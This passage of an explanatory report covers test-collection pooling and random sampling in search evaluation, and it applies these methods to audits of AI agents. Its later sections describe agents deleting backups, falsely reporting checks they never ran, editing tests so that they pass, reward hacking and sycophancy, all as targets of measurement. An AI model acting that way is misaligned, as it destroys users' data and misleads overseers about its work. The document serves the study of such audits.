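Sabir searched differently from most systems, which gave heavy weight to the words in a task's title. It built its queries from the 250 terms that were most common in documents already judged relevant to the same task in the old collection, and so found relevant stories that used other words. On average, a title word appeared in about 72% of the known relevant documents in AQUAINT, compared with 59% in the old collection. The figure was higher in AQUAINT for 48 of the 50 tasks.

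This probably happens because a larger collection has more documents that contain the title words. Well-designed systems rank these documents first, and once there are enough of them, they fill the top 55 places. Assessors then never see relevant documents that use different wording. A pool of fixed depth can therefore work well on one collection and be biased on a larger one.

TREC's web collections of 2004 and 2005 were larger again, with 25 million documents each. Title words were still very common in the documents at rank 1,000, far below the pool's cut-off, but the 2005 collection did fairly well in the leave-out test, with an average change of 3.9%. Nearly all the runs had relied on title words, so when the test removed one group, the others had already found the same kind of document. The test can detect that a kind of document is missing from the pool only if at least one contributor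 has looked for that kind.

A different problem affected TREC's Deep Learning track, which tests neural search models. *TREC Deep Learning Track* (2021) reports that the track's earlier judgments were complete enough to score a new system without further judging. For 2021, the organisers enlarged the collection of passages almost 16-fold, to 138 million. *Too many Relevants* (Voorhees, Craswell and Lin, 2022) explains that most tasks then had so many relevant documents that the judging budget ran out before assessors could find an adequate sample of them.

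Suppose a task has 1,000 relevant passages. Ten systems could each fill their top ten with different relevant passages, and all would have a precision of 1.0. The score would be saturated, meaning it had reached its ceiling, and couldn't be used to tell which system is best. An eleventh system could return ten other relevant passages and score zero because no assessor had read them. Voorhees and colleagues found that recall was unreliable even for the systems used to build the collection. The usual checks on a collection's quality failed too, because they depend on the same scores.

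The organisers responded with a rule of thumb about relevance density, the fraction of judged items that are relevant. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Deep Learning Track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) put the limit at 0.4 for each task, based on simulations that left out certain runs. If assessors still find half of what they read relevant, many relevant items probably remain unjudged. The eighth TREC had a density of about 0.05, with about 95 relevant documents per 1,740 judged.

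In 2022, an assessor began each task by judging up to 100 passages from the pool. The assessor dropped the task if at least half of them were relevant, or if none were. Otherwise judging continued, and a program used the labels so far to suggest the next 25 passages. A task entered the collection once the assessor had judged at least 150 passages and found more than three relevant ones, provided that less than 40% of the judged passages were relevant. Seventy-six tasks qualified. In 2021, 17 tasks failed to reach the stopping point.

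The rule makes the collection more reusable partly by excluding broad questions. This changes the sampling frame as well as the pool, so the scores describe systems' performance on the narrower questions that remain.

### Judging only what a new system adds

When a new system arrives, the evaluator can also extend the pool by judging only the documents from that system that are not already in it. Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) did this in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. They pooled the top 100 documents from 11 search systems on four datasets. Pooling cut the total number of judgments from 1.91 million to 0.65 million because the systems returned many of the same documents.

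Nelson and colleagues also ran a leave-out test. They grouped the systems into six families, five built on different embedding models (which turn text into lists of numbers for comparison) and one on keyword matching. They removed each family's unique documents in turn and treated them as not relevant.

| Dataset | Pairs that changed places | Largest fall in nDCG over the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| FiQA (questions about finance) | 8 | 0.033 |
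| TREC-COVID (research on the pandemic) | 10 | 0.055 |
| FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) | 1 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions (general questions) | 0 | 0.008 |

The same 11 systems therefore made a reliable pool for one dataset and a poor one for another. Nelson and colleagues attribute the good result on Natural Questions to greater overlap between families. A group of systems that worked for one set of tasks may not be diverse enough for another.

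Judging each family's additions necessarily removed all 19 errors, because it restored the complete pool used as the reference. The experiment's useful result is how much leaving the additions unjudged harms the results. The experiment does not test whether GPT-4.1's labels match those of human assessors.

Extending the pool can also change older results. A system's precision over its top ten stays the same, but its recall falls when a new system finds more relevant documents. Suppose system X finds both known relevant documents for one task and one of four for another, while system Y finds one of the two for the first task and two of the four for the second. Average recall is 0.63 for X and 0.50 for Y. A new system then finds six more relevant documents for the first task. The averages fall to 0.25 for X and 0.31 for Y, so Y now ranks above X, although neither has returned anything new.

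Nelson and colleagues looked for such reversals in nDCG by adding their systems in 500 random orders per dataset. They found reversals on two datasets, but only between systems whose scores differed by less than 0.001. In a later application, the pool grew from 5 to 62 configurations of a news search system over four weeks. It needed about 766,000 judgments, which cost about $800, instead of 3.77 million.

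### Pools of behaviours

When a pool is built to study an agent's misbehaviour, the contributors are the people and programs that look for it. They can include human red teams, who try to provoke failures, and automated auditors, which are models given the same job. Different prompts and scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) can also count as contributors. Each contributor submits its k most worrying transcripts. Experts check the transcripts without knowing who submitted them, and the pool becomes a list of the distinct behaviours they confirm.

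In search, the systems that fill the pool are also scored on it, whereas in an audit the auditors fill the pool and the agents are scored. To compare the four agents in the running example, the evaluator has to test every agent for every pooled behaviour. If a red team got agent A to delete a backup, agents B, C and D should face the same situation. An exact replay is often impossible because the auditor adapts to what the agent does, but the evaluator can reuse the opening instructions and allow each agent the same number of attempts.

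Step 5 of the pooling procedure becomes dangerous here. When a search pool omits relevant documents, a new system scores too low, so if it still beats its predecessors, it is probably better than they are. But an incomplete pool of misbehaviour makes a new agent look safer than it is if the agent fails in ways nobody has seen before. The evaluator should therefore report only that the auditors did not find a behaviour, not that the agent lacks it.

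Every new agent needs its own audit as well as a test on the existing list of behaviours, and the older agents should be tested for any new behaviours found. This is incremental pooling again, but it saves less because each attempt must be judged separately. Only the list of behaviours and the situations that bring them out can be reused.

The 0.4 limit on relevance density came from simulations with search results, and there is no reason to expect it to suit an audit, but the reasoning behind it still applies. An evaluator can count how many of the last 25 confirmed transcripts added a behaviour to the list. If ten did, the search is far from finished. The pool can't show how common any of these behaviours is, because the auditors went looking for them. Estimating how common they are requires a random sample.

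### Merging duplicates

Search evaluators have to merge duplicates too. In 2021, 1,715 of the Deep Learning track's 10,828 passage judgments were of near-duplicates of other passages. The following year, the organisers grouped near-identical passages beforehand, had assessors judge one from each group, and copied its label to the rest. Craswell and colleagues estimate that without this step they could have covered 64 tasks instead of 76.

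Copying labels to duplicates has large effects when a passage has many of them. On one task, assessors had marked four passages as "highly relevant", and after copying there were 42,396. Counting duplicates also raised many runs' precision in the top ten, because those runs had returned several copies of the same relevant passage. A count of misbehaviour can be inflated in the same way if an auditor provokes one failure forty times and each instance is counted as a separate behaviour.

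Grouping transcripts requires a written rule for what counts as the same behaviour. It could specify what the agent did, what prompted it and who was misled or harmed. An agent that falsely claims to have run the unit tests and one that falsely claims to have checked a backup would both come under "reports a check it never ran". Editing a test so that it passes would belong in a separate group. Each transcript should keep its own label, because two transcripts in one group can differ far more than two near-identical passages.

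The rule for what counts as a separate behaviour affects the leave-out test. If every variation counts as a new behaviour, each auditor will seem to have found many things that the others missed, and the pool will look far from complete, but if one entry called "dishonesty" covers everything, no auditor will have found anything unique. The evaluator should settle the rule before learning which auditor found what. Two people can then group the same transcripts separately to see whether the rule is clear enough.

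### How much auditors differ

An evaluator can easily produce ten automated auditors by running one model ten times, but they may all try the same approaches, just as the web search systems all relied on title words. An auditor widens the pool only if it tries something the others don't, and changing the model or its instructions may achieve that.

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested how much an auditor's results depend on the material it receives. They used Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents a situation and plays both the user and the computer system. The target model responds, and judge models score the transcript from 1 to 10 for a named behaviour. Some auditors got no extra material, some got a real codebase for inspiration, and others got transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark. The table gives average scores for reward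 hacking, defined here as using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. Each average comes from 20 audits, except one, which comes from 18.

| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
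| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5's score as a target ranged from 1.3 to 9.1, depending on the auditor and the material it was given. The transcripts may not have mattered much, because they came with the benchmark's abstract, and giving auditors the abstract alone produced most of the increase. When Slater and colleagues used another team's description of reward hacking instead, the transcripts no longer raised the scores, but a set of codebases still lowered them for three of the four pairs.

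The material could also change a comparison between targets. For sycophancy, defined here as supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user, the GPT-5.6 auditor gave DeepSeek an average of 5.7 and Grok 3.4 when it had no extra material. With the codebase, the averages were 4.1 and 5.0. The original gap had disappeared, and the new averages are close enough that their order could be due to chance.

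When GPT-5.6 audited for harmful compliance without the codebase, safeguards blocked it as a possible cybersecurity risk and it produced nothing. Such refusals should be recorded as missing contributions, because "no misbehaviour found" would wrongly imply that the audit had been completed.

Slater and colleagues recommend piloting an audit with several auditor models, which is sensible for a pool too. Their scores measure how strongly one named behaviour appeared, so they don't show that auditors with different material discover different behaviours. To test that, an evaluator would have to list what each auditor found and run a leave-out test.

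### A leave-out test with three auditors

Suppose three auditors have examined agents A to D. Auditors 1 and 2 use the same model with slightly different prompts, and auditor 3 is a human red team. Their findings form a pool of 21 behaviours once duplicates are merged. The evaluator tests every agent once for each behaviour, which produces 84 transcripts for the experts to read. This table of invented results shows how many of the behaviours each agent displayed.

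| Auditors that found the behaviour | Behaviours | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Only 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| **Whole pool** | **21** | **8** | **10** | **12** | **15** |

Agent A looks best and agent D worst. The evaluator leaves out an auditor by deleting the behaviours that only that auditor found and adding up the columns again.

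| Left out | Behaviours deleted | A | B | C | D | Pairs that changed places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 0 |
| Auditor 2 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 0 |
| Auditor 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Auditors 1 and 2 together | 10 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 2 |

Auditors 1 and 2 belong to the same family, so the test leaves them out together. This removes almost half the pool and drops agent A from first place to third. Leaving out only one of them changes almost nothing, because the other contributes nearly all the same items, so that result doesn't show that the pool is nearly complete.

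The same figures show how much each contributor added. Auditor 1 found 14 behaviours. Adding auditor 2 brought the total to only 15, and adding the red team brought it to 21. If there is money for a fourth contributor, a different model or a second red team with other expertise is more likely to find something new than another prompt for the same model.

The evaluator has little basis for choosing between agents A, B and C, because their order depends on who looked for misbehaviour. Agent D showed the most misbehaviour in every version of the table.

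## Drawing a random sample to judge

An evaluator can estimate how often agents misbehave by judging only a random sample of items. If the evaluator knows each item's chance of being drawn, the labels give an estimate for the whole set and a standard error, which is roughly how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value.

Search researchers turned to random sampling around 2005. Until then, they had mostly saved effort by judging shallower pools or by steering assessors towards documents that looked relevant. In *A Sampling Technique for Efficiently Estimating Measures of Query Retrieval Performance*, Aslam, Pavlu and Yilmaz (2005) objected that both approaches tend to give biased scores when judgments are few, with errors that lean in one direction and do not average out. They proposed treating a score as the average result of a random experiment, which an evaluator can estimate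 by running the experiment a limited number of times, much as a pollster estimates a candidate's support by calling some of the voters.

### Weighting each judgment

Suppose a run returns 1,000 documents for a task and 250 of them are relevant, but the evaluator doesn't know that number. The evaluator could draw documents at random, each with an equal chance, and use the share of relevant documents in the sample as an estimate for the whole run. Aslam and Pavlu calculate that 50 draws would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.12, and 500 draws about ±0.04.

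Relevant documents tend to be near the top of a ranking, so it may help to sample more heavily there. In *A Statistical Method for System Evaluation Using Incomplete Judgments*, Aslam, Pavlu and Yilmaz work through an example in which each of the first 500 documents is three times as likely to be drawn as each of the last 500. The share of relevant documents in such a sample would usually be higher than in the full ranking, because the top half is over-represented. Weighting the judgments corrects for this.

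The weights come from the inclusion probabilities. If item i has inclusion probability π_i, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, named after two statisticians, counts it as 1/π_i items. A document with a one-in-ten chance of entering the sample therefore stands for ten documents. Let y_i be 1 if item i has the property of interest and 0 if it does not. The estimated number of items with the property is

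$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where S is the sample. Dividing by N, the number of items in the whole set, gives the estimated rate.

To see why this is unbiased, let I_i be 1 if item i enters the sample and 0 otherwise. The labels are fixed, so I_i is the only random part, and its average over all possible samples is π_i. Then

$$E[\hat{T}] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} E[I_i]\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

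which is the true total. The proof doesn't depend on how the evaluator chose the probabilities. It requires only that the evaluator knows them for the sampled items, and that every item with the property had some chance of selection.

A wrong guess about where the relevant documents are therefore does not bias the estimate, but it does make it less precise. In the scheme above, Aslam and colleagues calculate how many draws would bring the interval down to ±0.03. With equal chances it takes 833. With the uneven chances it takes 463 if all 250 relevant documents are in the top half, and 1,944 if they are all in the bottom half. (The calculation allows the same document to come up more than once.)

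An agent's success rate is a total divided by N, so the estimator applies to it directly. Average precision is harder to estimate because it depends on pairs of labels. A relevant document at rank 10 contributes the precision at rank 10, which depends on how many of the nine documents above it are relevant.

### Inferred average precision

Yilmaz and Aslam, in *Inferred AP*, dealt with this using the simplest kind of sample, in which every document in the pool has the same inclusion probability. They started by describing average precision as an experiment:

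1. Pick a relevant document at random and note its rank k in the run. If the run did not return it, record 0 and stop.
2. Pick a rank at random from 1 to k.
3. Record 1 if the document at that rank is relevant and 0 if it is not.

Steps 2 and 3 give, on average, the precision at rank k. Step 1 averages those precisions over all the relevant documents, which is the definition of average precision.

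With a partial set of judgments, the evaluator estimates the precision at each relevant document that the assessors found:

$$\hat{P}(k) = \frac{1}{k} + \frac{d}{k}\cdot\frac{r + \varepsilon}{r + n + 2\varepsilon}$$

Here d is the number of documents above rank k that belong to the pool. Of these, assessors judged r relevant and n not relevant. The small constant ε prevents division by zero when they judged none. Inferred AP is the mean of these estimates over all the relevant documents in the sample, with a zero for each one that the run did not return.

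Suppose assessors find a relevant document at rank 10. Eight of the nine documents above it are in the pool, and the assessors have judged four of those eight and found three relevant. Ignoring ε, the estimated precision at rank 10 is 1/10 + (8/10)(3/4) = 0.70. The 1/10 is for the document itself. Three quarters of the eight pooled documents are estimated to be relevant, because three of the four judged ones are. The ninth document is counted as not relevant because it is outside the pool.

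Inferred AP thus estimates the score that judging the whole pool would have produced, so any bias in the pool also affects the estimate. Search evaluators accept this because relevant documents are too rare to sample from the entire collection. Evaluators of agents are better placed because they have a complete list of the transcripts and can sample from all 2,000.

When a small sample in their experiments contained no relevant document, Yilmaz and Aslam discarded it and drew another, because the score is undefined without one. Copying this would be risky, because it makes relevant documents slightly more likely to enter the final sample than the stated probability implies. The effect can be substantial when misbehaviour is rare. If 20 of 2,000 transcripts are bad and an evaluator draws 200, starting again whenever a sample contains no bad ones, the estimated number of bad transcripts would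 average about 23 instead of 20.

### Favouring documents that rank high

Uniform sampling spends many judgments on documents far down the rankings, where they have little effect on average precision. Aslam and Pavlu's method, statAP, gives documents near the top a greater chance. In a run of Z documents, the document at rank r gets the weight

$$W(r) = \frac{1}{2Z}\left(1 + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{r+1} + \cdots + \frac{1}{Z}\right)$$

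In a run of 1,000 documents, rank 1 has about 2.6 times the weight of rank 100 and 8.5 times the weight of rank 1,000. The method averages each document's weights over all the runs, so the documents that many systems rank high get the most weight.

For most ways of drawing an uneven sample without repeats, inclusion probabilities are hard to calculate. Aslam and Pavlu avoided the problem with a procedure from the 1950s. To draw m documents:

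1. Sort the documents by weight and divide them into buckets of m documents each.
2. Pick a bucket m times, allowing repeats. A bucket's chance on each pick is the sum of its documents' weights.
3. From a bucket that came up j times, draw j different documents with equal chances.

A bucket whose weights add up to g comes up mg times on average. Those picks are spread evenly over its m documents, so each document has an inclusion probability of mg/m = g. A relevant document from a bucket with g = 0.25 counts as 1/0.25 = 4 relevant documents.

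The estimated number of relevant documents, $\hat{R}$, is the sum of 1/π_i over the relevant documents in the sample. The estimated precision at rank k is a similar sum over those at rank k or above, divided by k. If k_i is the rank of document i, the two combine into

$$\widehat{AP} = \frac{1}{\hat{R}}\sum_{i \in S,\; y_i = 1}\frac{\hat{P}(k_i)}{\pi_i}$$

Although $\hat{R}$ is unbiased, this ratio is not guaranteed to be. Aslam and Pavlu saw a slight upward bias in some results and considered it negligible.

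The table compares both sampling methods with shallow pools on the runs from the eighth TREC. A run's error is the difference between its estimated MAP and its MAP with the full set of judgments. The table gives the root mean square error, which is the square root of the mean squared error across runs.

| Share of the pool judged | Method | Tau | Error in MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Pool of each run's top document | 0.74 | 0.068 |
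| 2% | statAP | 0.85 | 0.033 |
| 5% | Inferred AP | 0.84 | 0.046 |
| 10% | Inferred AP | 0.88 | 0.027 |
| 12% | Pool of each run's top ten | 0.91 | 0.057 |
| 12% | statAP | 0.96 | 0.011 |
| 30% | Inferred AP | 0.92 | 0.019 |

Shallow pools can rank systems well but still estimate a rate poorly. Judging the top ten documents from each run gives a tau of 0.91, but the error is still 0.057, when a typical run has a MAP of about 0.25. Judging the top ten documents instead of only the top one requires seven times as many judgments but reduces the error by only a sixth, because most of the error is bias. The same increase in judgments reduces statAP's error by two thirds. Bpref, a score designed to tolerate missing labels, also ranks systems well at 10% of the pool, with a tau of 0.88, but its values differ from MAP by 0.148.

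These errors are small partly because MAP averages over 50 tasks. For one typical run, Aslam and Pavlu also compared the estimates for individual tasks with the true values, and found an error of 0.197 with 29 judgments per task and 0.074 with 200. A sample large enough to estimate an overall score can be far too small to establish how a system did on one task.

Aslam and Pavlu also checked whether the estimates support the same conclusions about pairs of runs as the full judgments. With the full judgments, one run was significantly better than the other in 6,528 cases. The same test on the statAP estimates gave the same result in 83% of these cases with 29 judgments per task, and in 95% with 200. Some differences were significant only with the estimates, 143 of them with 29 judgments per task and 211 with 200.

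The estimates were almost as accurate for runs that had not contributed to the pool as for those that had. But this doesn't rule out pool bias, because the reference scores depend on the same pool.

StatAP can include judgments that an evaluator already has. A document that assessors would have read in any case has an inclusion probability of 1, so it counts as one document. On the eighth TREC, a sample of 71 documents per task gave an error of 0.029. Adding a shallow pool of the same size, which shared about 21 documents with the sample, reduced the error to 0.016. Similarly, if a colleague picked out a few suspicious transcripts before the draw, each would count as one transcript and would not represent any others.

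Known inclusion probabilities can also keep judgments usable when sampling goes wrong. *Million Query Track 2007 Overview* (Allan, Carterette and colleagues, 2007) reports that a server malfunction changed how the track sampled documents for statAP. The organisers could still use the judgments because they could calculate every selected document's inclusion probability, but the estimates were less accurate than planned.

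### Strata and confidence intervals

Kanoulas (2009), in *Building Reliable Test and Training Collections in Information Retrieval*, worked out how uncertain inferred AP is. Part of the uncertainty arises because the sample contains only some of the relevant documents. The rest arises because the precision at each of them is itself an estimate. If assessors judge a fraction p of the pool and find m relevant documents, the variance, which is the square of the standard error, is

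$$\mathrm{Var} = (1-p)\,\frac{s^2}{m} + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{k}\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat{P}(k)\big]$$

Here s² measures how much the estimated precisions vary, and the sum runs over the ranks of the m relevant documents. To get the variance of the mean over Q tasks, the evaluator adds the tasks' variances and divides by Q². A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

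Kanoulas tested these intervals on three TREC collections with 10%, 20% and 30% of the pool judged, and the great majority contained the true MAP. The intervals assume that estimates from repeated samples follow a normal distribution. In a statistical test over 100 samples from the eighth TREC, the estimates for 90% of the runs were consistent with that assumption.

Kanoulas also extended inferred AP to stratified sampling. The evaluator divides the documents into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and samples each at its own rate. For example, assessors might judge 90% of the documents that systems rank highest and 30% of the others. Every document within a stratum has the same inclusion probability, so the method stays as simple as uniform sampling there. It estimates how many relevant documents each stratum holds and uses those estimates to combine the strata. Kanoulas reports that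 stratifying makes inferred AP much more efficient.

Stratified sampling suits transcripts well. Transcripts have no ranks, but a scanner (a program or model that takes little compute and looks for suspicious passages) can sort them into strata. Experts can then read a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the rest.

### Judging whatever separates two systems

Someone who only wants to know which system is better may not need a random sample. *Minimal Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (Carterette, Allan and Sitaraman, 2006) describes an algorithm that picks whichever document would reveal most about the difference between two systems.

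It relies on another way of writing average precision. Let x_i be 1 if document i is relevant and 0 otherwise, and let R be the number of relevant documents. Then

$$AP = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ge i}\frac{x_i\,x_j}{\max(\mathrm{rank}_i,\, \mathrm{rank}_j)}$$

Each pair of relevant documents, including each document paired with itself, adds one divided by the rank of whichever document is further down the list. The numerator of the difference between two systems' scores is one system's sum minus the other's, so the algorithm can calculate how much any single judgment might change it.

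Before any judgments are made, the effect of finding a document relevant is proportional to its weight, which is the difference between 1/rank in one system and 1/rank in the other. A document at rank 1 in one and rank 10 in the other has a weight of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. One at rank 3 in both has a weight of zero, because finding it relevant would help both systems equally. The full algorithm also accounts for what a verdict of "not relevant" would rule out. After each judgment, it recalculates the weights and presents the document with the largest possible effect. With several systems, it uses the largest effect on any pair.

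To decide when to stop judging, the algorithm assumes that each unjudged document has a 50% chance of being relevant. It then calculates how often the leading system would stay ahead across all possible labels for those documents. Judging can end when this figure reaches 95%. The figure depends on the 50% assumption, and it does not measure how well the result would hold up on new tasks.

Carterette and colleagues tried the algorithm on eight systems and 60 new tasks. Six people made 2,200 judgments in total, working two and a half hours each, while a pool of the top 100 documents would have required 18,537. The resulting ranking matched the systems' order on 200 older tasks with full judgments, except that the two worst systems were swapped. Simulations with existing judgments suggested that such a collection could often rank a new system correctly too.

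The scores themselves were far less informative. They ranged from 0.158 to 0.194, while the same systems had scored from 0.109 to 0.296 on the older tasks. Counting every unjudged document as half relevant pulls the scores of good and bad systems towards the same value.

The same weakness appeared in an earlier version of the algorithm. Carterette and Allan (2005), in *Incremental Test Collections*, compared its scores with those from TREC's full judgments. With an average of 59 judgments per pair of systems, the correlation was 0.44 for a system's score and 0.75 for the difference between two systems. With 919 judgments, the correlations rose to 0.87 and 0.96.

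Allan and colleagues used Minimal Test Collections and statAP side by side on a collection of 25 million web pages. One run from the University of Amsterdam had a MAP of 0.16 on 149 tasks from earlier tracks. On the new tasks, statAP estimated its MAP at 0.20, while Minimal Test Collections gave it an expected score of 0.06. The scores need not match exactly because the tasks differed, but 0.06 would be a seriously misleading estimate of the run's performance.

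The algorithm is less useful for comparing success rates. Average precision gives some documents much more influence than others, whereas each of an agent's 500 transcripts contributes 1/500 to its success rate. An evaluator could still skip tasks on which automatic tests have already settled both agents' results, since reading those transcripts can't change the comparison.

### Selection that depends on earlier results

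Adaptive selection uses the judgments so far to decide what to read next. Some pooling strategies do this by returning to a productive run. Bandit methods, named after the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, also try other runs occasionally in case they have become more productive.

Such methods find relevant items quickly and could help experts build a list of misbehaviours, but the share of bad items among those selected is not an estimate of the overall rate. If experts follow a scanner's suggestions and find 60 bad transcripts out of 200, the 30% reflects how well the scanner works as well as how the agents behave. Weighting can't correct this if the scanner always presents its top suggestion, because at each step the other transcripts have no chance of being selected.

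The evaluator can keep the speed and still estimate a rate by making each choice partly random and recording the probabilities. Suppose the experts have already found F bad transcripts before a particular draw. The program then draws one unread transcript, which had probability q of selection on that draw. If y is 1 when the transcript is bad and 0 otherwise, this single draw gives the estimate

$$\hat{T}_{\text{draw}} = F + \frac{y}{q}$$

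By the same argument as before, y/q averages to the number of bad transcripts still unread, so the estimate is unbiased no matter how earlier results influenced q. The evaluator averages the estimates from all the draws.

The drawback is that transcripts that were very unlikely to be drawn can dominate the result. Suppose the program follows the scanner 90% of the time and otherwise picks an unread transcript uniformly at random. Early on, a transcript that the scanner rates as harmless has about a 1 in 20,000 chance on each draw. If it turns out to be bad, it adds 20,000/200 = 100 cases to the final average over 200 draws. Making half the draws uniformly at random reduces this to about 20, but then the experts find fewer bad transcripts.

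### A rate from flagged and unflagged transcripts

A stratified sample is simpler to run. Suppose a scanner flags 100 of the 2,000 transcripts because the agent may have reported a check it never ran. Experts can read 200, so they draw 80 at random from the flagged group and 120 at random from the other 1,900.

| Group | Transcripts | Read | Bad | Inclusion probability | Each bad one counts as | Estimated bad |
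|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Unflagged | 1,900 | 120 | 3 | 0.063 | 15.83 | 47.5 |
| **Total** | **2,000** | **200** | **43** | | | **97.5** |

The weighted estimate is 97.5 bad transcripts, or 4.9%. The raw share in the sample is 43/200, or 21.5%, which is far too high because the experts read flagged transcripts at nearly 13 times the rate of the others. Counting only the bad transcripts that the scanner flagged gives 50/2,000, or 2.5%, which is too low because, by the weighted estimate, the scanner missed about half of them.

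For the standard error, let group h have N_h transcripts, of which experts read n_h and find a share p_h bad. The variance of the estimated total is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{T}) = \sum_h N_h^2\left(1 - \frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h - 1}$$

The factor in the large brackets shrinks to zero as the experts' sample approaches the whole group. The flagged group contributes 6.3 and the unflagged group 692.7. The square root of their total, 699, gives a standard error of about 26 transcripts, or 1.3 percentage points.

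The unflagged group therefore accounts for 99% of the variance. Its estimate rests on three finds, and a count that small varies a lot by chance. Another random draw of 120 could easily have turned up one bad transcript, making the overall estimate 66, or five, making it 129. In the flagged group, one find more or less changes the overall estimate by only 1.25.

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 46 to 149 transcripts, or 2.3% to 7.5%. It is only a rough guide here, because the same calculation for the unflagged group alone gives an interval from an impossible −4 to 99. The normal distribution is symmetric, but an estimated count near zero can be too low by much more than it can be too high. Kanoulas's intervals could rely on the normal distribution because they were based on averages over many relevant documents in 50 tasks.

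A better interval includes every true number of bad transcripts that is compatible with finding three. If 10 or fewer of the 1,900 were bad, the chance of finding three or more would be below 2.5%, and if 133 or more were bad, the chance of finding three or fewer would be below 2.5%. The interval is therefore 11 to 132. Adding 50 for the flagged group, which has little uncertainty, gives about 61 to 182, or 3.1% to 9.1%. The upper end is noticeably higher than in the normal interval.

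The experts could also have divided their reading better. If they had ignored the scanner and drawn 200 transcripts from the full list, the standard error would have been about 29, so this use of the scanner gained very little. They spent 80 readings on the group that contributed almost nothing to the uncertainty. For the most precise total, the number read in each group should be proportional to

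$$N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

That means about 29 flagged and 171 unflagged transcripts, which would reduce the standard error to 23. The evaluator doesn't know p_h beforehand but can estimate it roughly from a small pilot or a previous audit. The original split, however, would find more cases for developers to study, 43 instead of about 19. If a model judge has labelled every transcript, those labels can also make the estimate more precise, provided the evaluator combines them with the sample correctly.

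These standard errors don't account for mistakes in the experts' labels or differences between these tasks and others. Comparing the four agents is also harder than estimating the overall rate. Each agent has 500 transcripts, so each bad one found in the unflagged sample raises that agent's estimated rate by 15.83/500, or 3.2 percentage points. If two of the three found came from agent A and none from agent B, the unflagged transcripts would add 6.3 points to A's estimated rate and nothing to B's.

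## Dividing the budget between tasks and judgments

An evaluator who samples at random must still decide how to spread the judgments across tasks. With 2,000 judgments, a search evaluator can read 100 documents for each of 20 tasks or 10 for each of 200. Evaluators of agents can similarly judge one attempt at each of many tasks or several attempts at each of a few. More tasks usually give a better estimate of the average score, but the judgments can be spread too thinly.

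### The Million Query Track

TREC tested thin judging on a large scale in 2007 and 2008. Allan and colleagues report that in the first year the organisers drew 10,000 short requests from a search engine's logs, and research groups searched 25 million web pages for every request. Each assessor saw ten random requests, chose one, wrote down what would count as relevant, and judged at least 40 pages. The pages were picked by StatAP, by Minimal Test Collections, or by the two methods alternately.

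*Evaluation Over Thousands of Queries* (Carterette, Pavlu and colleagues) reports 69,730 judgments for 1,692 tasks in its main phase. An older set, from earlier tracks, had 135,352 judgments for 149 tasks, or about 900 each. The new set had about 11 times as many tasks and about half as many judgments. Two methods, statAP and Minimal Test Collections, were each used to rank 24 runs on the new set. The statAP ranking had a rank correlation (tau) of 0.82 with the ranking on the older tasks, and the Minimal Test Collections ranking had a tau of 0.78. The tau between the two new rankings was 0.87.

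Carterette and colleagues then looked for the least work needed to produce a ranking that had a tau of 0.9 with the ranking from 1,000 tasks with 40 judgments each. Assessors took about five minutes to define a task and 14 minutes to judge 40 pages. The table shows the work needed with Minimal Test Collections.

| Judgments per task | Tasks needed | Assessor hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 85 |
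| 20 | 250 | 50 |
| 40 | 200 | 63 |

The article prints 44 hours for the middle row, but its formula gives 50. The first row's figure of 600 tasks is lenient, because average tau reached 0.9 only at 900 tasks and was within the margin of error at 600. With five judgments per task, even 1,000 tasks were not enough. Making very few judgments per task took many hours because assessors had to define so many tasks.

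In the second year, the organisers divided the budget into five equal parts of about 3,200 judgments. One part covered 400 tasks with 8 judgments each, the next covered 200 with 16 each, and so on up to 25 with 128 each. *Million Query Track 2008 Overview*, by Allan, Aslam and colleagues, reports 15,211 judgments on 784 tasks. It counts a ranking as stable when 95% of the variance that could affect the order came from real differences between systems. Minimal Test Collections needed 83 tasks and about 1,700 judgments to reach this level, roughly the number of judgments made for a single task at the eighth TREC. Stable scores required more, at 129 tasks and about 2,650 judgments with statAP.

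Scores from very few judgments were also too high. StatAP gave the best run a MAP of 0.37 on the tasks with 8 judgments and 0.25 on those with 128. The two groups contained different tasks, but most of the better runs showed the same trend. One reason may be that statAP cannot score a task until assessors find a relevant document, so it could score only 271 of the 403 tasks with 8 judgments. Allan and colleagues recommended at least 40 judgments per task.

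The best way to divide the budget also depends on how the evaluator picks the documents to judge. *Evaluation Effort, Reliability and Reusability in XML* found that shallow pools for many tasks were better than deep pools for a few. But judging the whole pool for fewer tasks was better than judging a random sample of each pool for more tasks.

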